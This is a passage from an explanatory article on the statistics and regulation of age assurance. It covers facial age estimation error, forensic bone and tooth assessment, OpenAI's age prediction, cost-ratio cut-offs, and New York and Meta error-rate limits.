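| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1.5% | less than one in a billion |

The 0.8 is an assumption, but Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits suggest it is realistic. As described earlier, software put him about five years above his age, often throughout the series. Hanaoka and colleagues report results for 33 algorithms, whose mean absolute error (MAE) on his portraits ranges from 3.0 to 10.8 years. The average change from one portrait to the next is much smaller, between 0.95 and 3.1 years. The algorithm with the smallest daily change also has the largest MAE, so steady estimates do not indicate accuracy.

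For the median algorithm, the daily change in estimated age is 1.6 years. If the part of the error that varies from day to day is independent and follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 1.4 years. For an estimator whose errors across different people have a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4 years, the errors on two photographs of the same person would then have a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. This rough calculation is based on one man, who may not be typical of teenagers.

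Video has the same problem on a larger scale. NIST also runs the algorithms on 30-second videos of 482 people who sit almost still, which gives about 900 frames per person. It measures how far each frame's estimate is from the average for that video. This measures only noise, so a program that returned 40 for every frame would get a perfect score.

A second photograph helps more if it differs from the first in some way. In the phone video of a NIST staff member mentioned earlier, the estimates tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. Taking the second photograph without the glasses would avoid repeating that error. Moving to better light might help for the same reason.

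A photograph taken at a known age would be far more useful than another one taken today, because it shows how much older or younger than their age the person looks. If the errors on the old and new photographs had a correlation of 0.8, the old one would cut the standard deviation from 2.5 years to 1.5. NIST plans to test software that uses such a reference photograph. In a minimum-age check, however, the person's age in the old photograph and the date it was taken would already give their date of birth, exactly or nearly. The technique seems better suited to checking that the photograph in a passport application is recent, another task that Hanaoka and colleagues list.

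### Knees and wisdom teeth

Different parts of the body may give more independent evidence than two pictures of one face. Mostad and colleagues measured this with the knee and wisdom-tooth scans described earlier. Their model gives each person a "knee age" and a "tooth age" in addition to their chronological age:

knee age = chronological age + *u*₁

tooth age = chronological age + *u*₂

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the person's own deviations, which average zero and follow a joint bell curve with a correlation between them. A doctor can see only which stage the knee has reached, not its knee age. In the model, a knee enters a stage when its knee age passes a fixed threshold. For males, the knee enters its final stage at a knee age of 18.3 and the wisdom tooth at a tooth age of 22.2. The program estimates the thresholds, the spreads and the correlation together from the volunteers' stages and known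 ages.

The correlation in the model describes whether, among people of the same age, those with more mature knees also tend to have more mature teeth. It differs from the correlation between knee and tooth stages in a group of mixed ages, which is bound to exist because both mature as people grow up.

For males, the estimated correlation is 0.1, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25 and an 88% probability that the true value is positive. Mostad and colleagues don't consider this proof of a correlation, and they think a model without one may be an acceptable approximation.

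If a doctor could read the knee age and tooth age exactly, adding the tooth to the knee would narrow the spread by 19% with no correlation between them, by 15% with a correlation of 0.1, and by 10% with a correlation of 0.25. So even at the top of the interval, the tooth adds about twice as much to the knee as a second photograph adds to the first, although teeth vary more than knees do.

These percentages depend only on the ratio of the two spreads, so they would not change if the published spreads were mislabelled, as they seem to be. Mostad and colleagues describe 1.5 years for the knee and 2.1 for the tooth as the intervals that contain 95% of males' transitions from one stage to the next. But three of their 279 males had a tooth in the final stage and a knee that was not, which requires a tooth age at least 3.9 years ahead of the knee age. This would almost never happen with intervals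 that narrow, but it would be unremarkable if 1.5 and 2.1 were standard deviations, which they very probably are.

The volunteers all lived in Germany. Among young asylum seekers, hunger or illness might delay the development of both knees and teeth, making the two more strongly correlated than in this study.

### Counting a person's appearance twice

In asylum cases, much of the other evidence consists of documents and people's impressions. Mostad and colleagues suggest using this evidence to set the age prior. The caseworker would choose a prior in which most people are minors if the documents are fairly strong and teachers' statements support the claim to be a minor, and one in which most are adults if there are no documents and the statements point to an adult.

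This works for bones and teeth, which a caseworker can't see, but it is riskier with a face estimate. A boy's face may be the reason a British immigration officer doubts that he is 16. If the officer chooses a prior to match that doubt and then applies the likelihood ratio from face software, his mature appearance counts twice. A teacher's statement has the same problem if the teacher is judging by looks, but not if the teacher knew the boy's younger brother and can work out the boy's age from his brother's.

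### How OpenAI predicts age

Lueks and colleagues distinguish age inference from age estimation. Inference typically uses a person's activity and account details, so it requires no photograph. OpenAI, Google and Meta use age inference.

OpenAI uses its age-prediction system to decide which ChatGPT users should get the under-18 version, which limits content such as sexual role play and graphic violence. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: the age of the account, the times of day when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, adds the general topics the user talks about.

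Some of these signals probably overlap. For example, school may affect both the hours when children are active and whether they ask about homework. A model trained on all the signals together can allow for this overlap. Multiplying the model's output by a likelihood ratio for the stated age would count the stated age twice, because the model has already used it.

When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it applies the under-18 version. An adult can appeal through the company Persona with a live selfie or an identity document, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may require both. A selfie has no birth date on it, so a check by selfie alone presumably relies on facial age estimation. Once Persona has verified a user's age, OpenAI stops predicting it. A user who doesn't appeal can keep using the under-18 version.

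According to the help page, predictions can change over time, so an adult can lose the adult version after months of use. If each month's prediction had a 2% chance of misclassifying a given adult and the errors were independent, 22% of adults would lose the adult version at some point in a year. The real errors are surely correlated, because an adult who behaves like a teenager in March probably still does in April. The system would then misclassify the same people repeatedly, and fewer people would be affected.

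Neither document gives an error rate, and the only figure comes from press reports. According to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the system misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases, and around 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. If the 12% applied to all of them, 12 million minors would have the adult version.

There is no corresponding figure for adults, so we can't calculate the likelihood ratio of a prediction. Suppose that 10% of users are minors and the system correctly identifies 88% of them. If it also misclassifies 10% of adults, about half of the people it places in the under-18 version are minors, compared with about a fifth if it misclassifies 40% of adults.

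A test by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, published on 7 October 2026, had much worse results. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, the testers registered accounts as adults and, over a week, sent 982 prompts with signs that the user was a teenager, such as mentions of homework, puberty or needing a lift from a parent. Some prompts gave the user's age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the ages in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the under-18 version.

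The system may miss a smaller share of teenagers than it did in this test. Prompts from the same account are not separate tests, so the number of accounts matters more than the 982 prompts. If there were ten accounts, a system that identified a quarter of such users within a week would still have about a 6% chance of missing all ten. A week may also be too short for a system that relies on patterns of use over time. But few adults tell a chatbot that they are 13, so the statement should have a high likelihood ratio. A system that combined its evidence well would probably react to it quickly, and the test is good evidence that OpenAI's system did not.

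Adding more signals reduces privacy. Lueks and colleagues explain that under European Commission guidelines for online platforms, a provider must use the least intrusive of comparably effective methods. That is a reason to measure how much a new signal adds to the ones a service already has. Reading people's conversations is hard to justify if the topics mostly give the same information about age as the time of day.

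### How a first check changes the second

Many services start with a signal that is easy to collect and send only some people to a second check, as OpenAI does when it offers an appeal by selfie. The people who reach the second check have a different age mix from users overall, so that check needs a prior for that group.

Suppose the site in the example sends everyone with a behavioural flag to a face scan, whatever birth date they declared. Of 100,000 visitors, it sends 6,000 minors and 9,000 adults to the scan.

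| | All visitors | Visitors sent to the face scan |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are minors | 10% | 40% |
| Share of the adults who are under 25 | 23% | 62% |
| Probability that a visitor with an estimate of 20 is a minor | 11% | 19% |
| Share of adults estimated to be under 25 | 25% | 59% |

For an estimated age of 20, an operator who kept the original prior would get a risk of 11% instead of 19%. One who updated the base rate to 40% but kept the likelihood ratio of 1.1 would get 42.5%, which is much too high because the flag has also selected young adults, who often look 20.

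The last row shows that if the site uses a challenge age of 25 for the face scan, 59% of the adults who reach the scan would have to show a document. If the site planned from a test on all its adults, it would expect only a quarter of them to need one.

If the second check is an appeal, people also choose whether to take it. Suppose 90% of flagged adults appeal but only 30% of flagged minors do, perhaps because most minors expect to fail. Minors then make up 18% of the people scanned instead of 40%, and an estimate of 20 means a 7% probability of being a minor instead of 19%. If minors heard that the selfie check was easy to pass, more of them would appeal and the probability would rise, even with the same software.

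A second check also can't stop minors who are never sent to it. In the example, the behavioural software misses 4,000 of the 10,000 minors, so even a perfect face scan would leave 40% of the minors with access. The operator therefore needs to check the documents of two random samples of people. A sample of those sent to the scan shows the mix of ages in that group, and a sample of those not sent shows how many minors the first check missed.

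## Choosing a cut-off and an output that a rule can use

Even with an accurate probability that a visitor is a minor, an operator still has to choose the cut-off at which to restrict the visitor. The right cut-off depends on how bad it is to restrict an adult compared with letting a minor through. A cautious operator might restrict anyone with at least a 5% probability of being under age, while a lenient one might restrict nobody below 50%.

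### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose that wrongly admitting a minor costs *B* times as much as wrongly restricting an adult. If the second mistake has a cost of 1 and *P* is the probability that the visitor is a minor, admitting the visitor has an expected cost of *P* × *B* and restricting them has an expected cost of 1 − *P*. Restricting is the cheaper choice when

*P* × *B* > 1 − *P*, which rearranges to *P* > 1/(1 + *B*)

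| *B* | Restrict if the probability of being a minor is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 99 | 1% |

Mostad and colleagues derive the same rule for forensic age assessment. They start with the benefit of each of the two correct decisions and the harm of each of the two wrong ones. The rule adds the benefit lost through a wrong decision to the harm it does, so an operator needs only one total loss for each kind of mistake.

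In the earlier worked example, a visitor with an estimate of 20 had a 2.2%, 11% or 42.5% probability of being under 18, depending on whether 2%, 10% or 40% of the site's visitors were minors. With *B* = 1, the operator admits this visitor on all three sites. With *B* = 10, the operator admits the visitor on the first site and restricts them on the other two. The operator starts restricting the visitor when *B* rises above about 44 on the first site, 8 on the second and 1.4 on the third.

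### How large the ratio should be

Mostad and colleagues assume that reasonable values of *B* lie between 1 and 10. The lower end comes from guidelines on age assessment, several of which say that treating a child as an adult is the worse mistake. The upper end comes from criminal law, where the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That would correspond to a *B* of 10 or more. The mistakes can cause financial and moral harm to the individual and to society, and Mostad and colleagues call the choice of a number "an ethical decision" that can't be made with their mathematics.

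Choosing 10 just to be safe has drastic results with their data. They list the odds of adulthood for nine combinations of knee and wisdom-tooth development under twelve age priors, and the highest is 7.3. With *B* = 10, every one of these males would count as a child, including those with a fully mature knee and tooth. (The doubts raised earlier about the printed odds apply here too.)

The result changes if mistakes about people close to 18 matter less. Mostad and colleagues repeat the calculation, weighting each error in proportion to the person's distance from 18, so that misclassifying a boy of 16 counts twenty times as much as misclassifying one of 17.9. The highest odds then rise to 19.5, and a male with a mature knee and tooth is classified as an adult under three of the twelve priors.

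A range of 1 to 10 makes sense for a final decision about an asylum seeker or a defendant. It is probably much too low for a shop, where an adult who is challenged only has to show a driving licence. If a merchant considers an illegal sale a thousand times as bad as that delay, the cut-off is 0.1%. The effective ratio is lower if the second check sometimes fails. If a fifth of challenged minors get through with a borrowed card, a challenge prevents only four-fifths of the harm, and the ratio falls from 1,000 to 800.

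### The price of a challenge age

Most operators use a fixed challenge age instead of a probability. Hanaoka and colleagues measure how this affects adults with a figure they call inconvenience. It is the average false negative rate (FNR) from the legal age upwards, weighted by how many people of each age are likely to use the service, and is the adult counterpart of the ineffectiveness measure described earlier. NIST's table gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. The third column below shows the result for an imaginary estimator that makes no errors, which would challenge exactly the people younger than the challenge age.

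| Challenge age | Adults whom regula-000 sends to a further check | Adults whom an error-free estimator would send |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 25.5% | 24.1% |

The two columns are nearly the same, so almost all of the inconvenience comes from the safety margin. Better software reduces this inconvenience mainly by making it safe to use a lower challenge age. Software can also inconvenience few adults because it overestimates ages. At a challenge age of 25, hzailu-001 inconveniences only 4.8% of adults, but it overestimates so many ages that more than half of 17-year-olds also pass.

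Hanaoka and colleagues reject the argument that adults younger than the challenge age should expect a check and that their inconvenience should count for less. Their reason is that operators need a challenge age only because the software is imperfect.

### The probability rule inside a fixed challenge age

An operator who sets a challenge age of 25 implicitly accepts some probability of admitting a minor, and NIST's figures show roughly what it is. Suppose an operator with 100,000 visitors uses the regula-000 software and is considering raising the challenge age from 25 to 28. The minors are spread evenly from age 14 to 17, and the adults from 18 to 71.

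| Share of minors | Extra minors challenged | Extra adults challenged | Adults per minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 6,300 | 405 |
| 10% | 78 | 5,800 | 74 |
| 40% | 310 | 3,800 | 12 |

The last column gives the odds that a visitor with an estimate between 25 and 28 is an adult, which is also the value of *B* at which the stricter policy becomes worthwhile. An operator who believes *B* is 50 should keep the lower challenge age on the first two sites and raise it on the third. An operator who uses 25 on every site admits visitors with a 0.25% probability of being a minor on the first site and a 7.5% probability on the third.

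The operator could instead fix *B* and let the challenge age vary. The next table shows this for *B* = 10, using the bell-curve estimator and age mixes from the earlier worked example.

| Share of minors | Estimate needed to pass | 17-year-olds who pass | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.8 | 37% | 4% |
| 10% | 20.3 | 9% | 10% |
| 40% | 22.4 | 1.5% | 16% |

On the site with few minors, more than a third of the 17-year-olds who try would get in. The rule minimises the total harm from mistakes over all visitors, and minors are so rare on this site that stopping most of them would restrict many more adults than *B* = 10 justifies. A regulator who finds this unacceptable either thinks *B* is higher than 10 or wants to give every child the same protection, whoever else uses the service. The second aim calls for a limit on the false positive rate (FPR).

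### Four kinds of output

The system that applies the rule might be a shop till, a website's access control or an AI chatbot with separate instructions for minors. It can receive the result of an age check in four forms:

| Output | What an auditor can check | What using it assumes | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated age: "20" | The errors at each age, on people of known age | That the recipient knows those errors, the users' age mix and a suitable cut-off | A user sends a poor photograph |
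| Interval: "16 to 24" | The share of intervals that contain the real age, and their width | That users resemble the people in the calibration set | An operator lowers the coverage, which narrows the interval |
| Probability: "11% under 18" | Whether about 11% of such users are minors | That the base rate and the ages behind it are right | An operator reports too low a base rate |
| Decision: "restrict", with error rates | The pass rate at each age | That someone chose a suitable cut-off and tested similar people | A developer tests mostly on young children |

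An age estimate on its own is easy to misuse. A chatbot told to treat under-18s differently, and told that the user's estimated age is 20, would probably just compare the two numbers. It couldn't tell from the estimate whether the probability that the user is a minor is 2% or 42%. Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem* describes a workshop talk in which Christopher Gaul of Cognitec similarly said that, to detect under-age users, a service should look at the probability of being below the threshold, not at the estimated age.

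Gaul also explained how a user could exploit estimators' shared pull toward the middle. A bad photograph gives the software less information, so the estimate moves closer to the average age in the training data. For the earlier network with an average training age of 30, 0.35% of 17-year-olds passed at a challenge age of 25. If a blurred photograph raises the standard deviation of the face's own error from 2.5 years to 4, and the network adjusts for this, about 12% pass. Checking that the camera sees a live person doesn't prevent this, because the person is real. Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium pointed out at the workshop that the check doesn't catch make-up that adds a few years either.

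An interval removes much of this advantage if it widens for bad photographs. Suppose the same network also reports its uncertainty correctly, and the operator requires the lower end of the interval to reach 18. If the interval is wide enough that 0.35% of 17-year-olds with sharp photographs again pass, only about 1% would pass with blurred ones. But the operator still has to choose the interval's coverage, which can determine whether a person passes. In the worked example, an estimate of 22 fails with a 90% interval, which starts at 17.9, but passes with an 80% interval, which starts at 18.8. A rule that requires the interval to lie above 18 is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the coverage.

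Of the four outputs, only the posterior probability gives the chance that this particular visitor is under the legal age, and the cost-ratio rule applies to it directly. Its weakness is that it depends on the base rate, which an operator that wants to keep its users could understate. If the operator reported that 2% of its users are minors when the real figure is 10%, a posterior of 11% would fall to 2.2% and, with *B* = 10, the visitor would be admitted instead of restricted. To make this harder, the operator can publish the base rate and the likelihoods separately, so that an auditor can check the base rate against a sample of documents and test the likelihoods in a laboratory.

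A decision is the hardest output to misapply, because the chatbot receives only an instruction to use the under-18 rules or not, with no number for a persistent user to dispute. Readers can still misread the error rates, since an FPR of 2.4% doesn't mean that an admitted user has a 2.4% chance of being a minor. A decision is also less flexible than a probability. If the user later mentions being 13, a program that kept only "adult" has no probability to update and has to start again.

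The chatbot should probably receive only the decision, while a separate program keeps the probability and updates it with new evidence. The operator should also record the software version, the base rate and the value of *B*, because nobody can later check whether the cut-off was reasonable without them.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Most official requirements describe good age checks in words, without setting an error rate or a base rate. Lueks and colleagues explain that the UK's Online Safety Act requires services with pornography to ensure that children are "not normally able to encounter" it. Ofcom's guidance calls for "highly effective" checks. Facial age estimation, identity documents and credit cards are acceptable, but a user's own statement that they are over 18 is not enough. The Act's phrase is about how often children get through, so it resembles a limit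 on the FPR, but it gives no number.

The European Commission's guidelines for online platforms use five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** how precisely the method determines whether a user is above or below the age limit.
- **Reliability:** whether it works consistently in real conditions and not only in a laboratory.
- **Robustness:** how hard it is to get around, given what minors of the relevant age are able to do.
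- **Non-intrusiveness:** how little it interferes with privacy and other rights. The provider may process only the age information it strictly needs, which favours passing on a yes or no over an exact age.
- **Non-discrimination:** whether it disadvantages or excludes some users, for example because of disability or ethnic origin.

Lueks and colleagues give no threshold for any of the five. A different provision of European law implicitly requires a posterior probability. The Digital Services Act bans advertising based on profiling when the platform "knows with reasonable certainty" that the recipient is a minor. The certainty required is about one person, but how certain a platform can be depends on the ages of its other users. Two platforms with the same software could get the same estimate for the same face, and only one might be reasonably certain that the person is a minor.

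ISO/IEC 27566, the international standard for age assurance, is unfinished. At the workshop, Allgrove said that the first part had been published but the other two were still committee drafts. The first part provides a framework and vocabulary. The third is meant to cover how to measure and compare age checks. Until it is final, there is no agreed international way to show that a check meets a given error rate.

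Tests provide evidence but do not set limits. Hanaoka and colleagues state that NIST's evaluation is not a certification programme and sets no minimum accuracy, because different applications have different needs. Australia ran a trial of age-check technology between February and June 2025, before its social media age limit took effect. According to the workshop report, some pupils at the participating schools opted out at first, but many of them joined later after watching their classmates take part. This probably made the sample more representative, because pupils who hesitate may differ from those who volunteer at once.

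### Numerical limits in New York and for Meta

Two American documents set numbers in the summer of 2026. Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act* reports that the final rules for the state's Act were issued on 28 July and take effect on 25 January 2027. The Act bars large social media platforms from showing personalised feeds to under-18s without a parent's consent. Platforms may choose how they check age, but the rules set maximum FPRs for five age bands, which are listed in Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*.

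The second document is a proposed settlement between Meta and a coalition of state attorneys general, who had accused the company of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use. It still needed a court's approval when the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced it on 26 August. The settlement limits the share of minors identified as over 18, as the Los Angeles Times' *How Meta, Google and TikTok are racing to guess your child's age* (2026) explains. For commercially available age checks, the limits are 3% for ages 13 to 15 and 10% for ages 16 and 17, according to a trade association quoted in Biometric Update's *Meta agrees to enhanced age assurance in $18B settlement*. This rate is the FPR as NIST defines it, not the share of minors among the people Meta treats as adults.

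The table compares the limits with the share of people at each age that two algorithms pass when the challenge age is 25, in tests on NIST's immigration-office photographs.

| Age | New York limit | Meta limit | regula-000 | yoti-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% | none | not tested | not tested |
| 8 to 12 | 1% | none | not tested | not tested |
| 13 | 1% | 3% (ages 13 to 15) | not tested | not tested |
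| 14 | 2% (ages 14 and 15) | 3% (ages 13 to 15) | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 15 | 2% (ages 14 and 15) | 3% (ages 13 to 15) | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| 16 | 8% | 10% (ages 16 and 17) | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| 17 | 15% | 10% (ages 16 and 17) | 2.4% | 11.0% |

With equal numbers of people at each age, yoti-001 stays within Meta's limits but passes 2.6% of 14- and 15-year-olds, which exceeds New York's limit. Of the 33 algorithms in NIST's August 2025 tables, 15 stay within New York's limits for ages 14 to 17 and 19 stay within Meta's. So existing software can meet the limits, at least with good photographs and a seven-year margin.

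The tiers allow more errors close to the age limit, much like the variable cost function that Mostad and colleagues tried. But a check can meet the limit for a wide age band and still have a high error rate at a single age. A check that passed 4% of 16-year-olds and 16% of 17-year-olds would average 10% and satisfy the settlement, but it would break New York's limit for 17-year-olds. An average can also hide a high error rate in one group. The algorithm innovatrics-000 passes 5.5% of 17-year-olds overall, well within both sets of limits, but it passes 20% (± 4) of East African women of that age.

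New York's rates exclude refusals and "inconclusive age assurance outcomes", and how testers count these could decide whether a product complies. Suppose the software checks 100 people aged 17, passes 10 as adults, identifies 40 as minors and can't decide about the other 50. The FPR is 10% if testers count all 100 but 20% if they count only the 50 with a clear result, and the limit is 15%. New York also requires methods to detect at least 98% of attempts to get around them, which a laboratory can measure only for the tricks it thinks of.

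The reported limits apply only to minors, so a check that treated everyone as a child would meet all of them. Platforms have a commercial reason not to do this, but adults wrongly treated as children would have no error-rate limit to cite. Greene (2026), in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, criticises the settlement partly because every user, adults included, has to go through age estimation. Meta does not have to ask for identity documents or video selfies, according to CNA's *Settlement requires Meta to check young users' ages*.

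Neither document fixes a base rate. Suppose three platforms each have minors spread evenly across ages 14 to 17, and each uses a check that passes exactly as many minors as New York allows. Suppose the check also passes 87.4% of adults, as regula-000 does at a challenge age of 25. All three platforms would comply, but minors would make up 0.2% of the people admitted if 2% of users are minors, 0.9% if 10% are, and 4.9% if 40% are.

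Under the settlement, an independent tester must certify the commercial products, and an auditor chosen jointly by Meta and the states reviews them each year. Biometric Update's *Meta’s accuracy minimums confirm that yes, some third-party age checks do work* suggests that vendors can simply cite their NIST results as a qualification. Those results are useful evidence, but they don't cover disguises or the whole process of a live service. The youngest tier also requires an error-free test on about 3,000 children under 8.

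### The objection to judging people by who else uses a service

Under a probability rule, two people who look the same age can get different treatment because they use different websites. An adult who has to show a passport on a site full of teenagers, but not on a mortgage site, can object that other people's ages are not evidence about theirs.

Lawyers know this worry from an example in the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. If the organisers sue a spectator at random, he is more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet most people think it would be wrong to find against him on that basis. Similarly, Mostad and colleagues note that, under guidelines for forensic age assessment, everyone has the right to an individual assessment.

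They answer that an assessment could rely on the medical findings alone if these were strong evidence, but the findings often aren't. When the evidence is weak, the best decision depends on the prior, and leaving out other information makes the decision worse without making it more individual.

An operator who uses a fixed challenge age still relies on assumptions about who the customers are, even without calculating the probability that a customer is a minor. People think 25 is a sensible threshold because they believe that few minors look 25 and that not too many adults will have to show a card. The second belief depends on who the customers are, and so does the share of admitted customers who are minors. In the example with regula-000, visitors estimated at 25 to 28 had a 0.25% probability of being a minor on one site and 7.5% on another.

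This reply refutes the claim that a fixed cut-off is neutral, but part of the objection still holds. With a fixed challenge age, everyone with the same estimate gets the same treatment, and a 17-year-old's chance of getting through doesn't depend on how many other children use the site. These advantages explain why a regulator might prefer to limit error rates even though a probability rule would make fewer serious mistakes overall.

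The objection is also stronger in some settings than in others. In the rodeo case, the verdict rests on statistics alone. On a website, the face provides evidence about the individual, users choose which site to visit, and an adult can overturn the result by proving their age. An asylum seeker without papers can't do that. Mostad and colleagues suggest grouping refugees by country of origin to choose a prior, which would make a boy's nationality, which he didn't choose, count for or against him in a decision he may have no means to rebut.

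An operator can answer much of the objection by using the base rate to choose one challenge age for the whole service, publishing that age and applying it to every visitor. The base rate then affects how strict the service is, but not how it treats one visitor compared with another. Adults without an identity document would still bear most of the burden, so the service should offer them another way to prove their age, such as confirmation from a bank.
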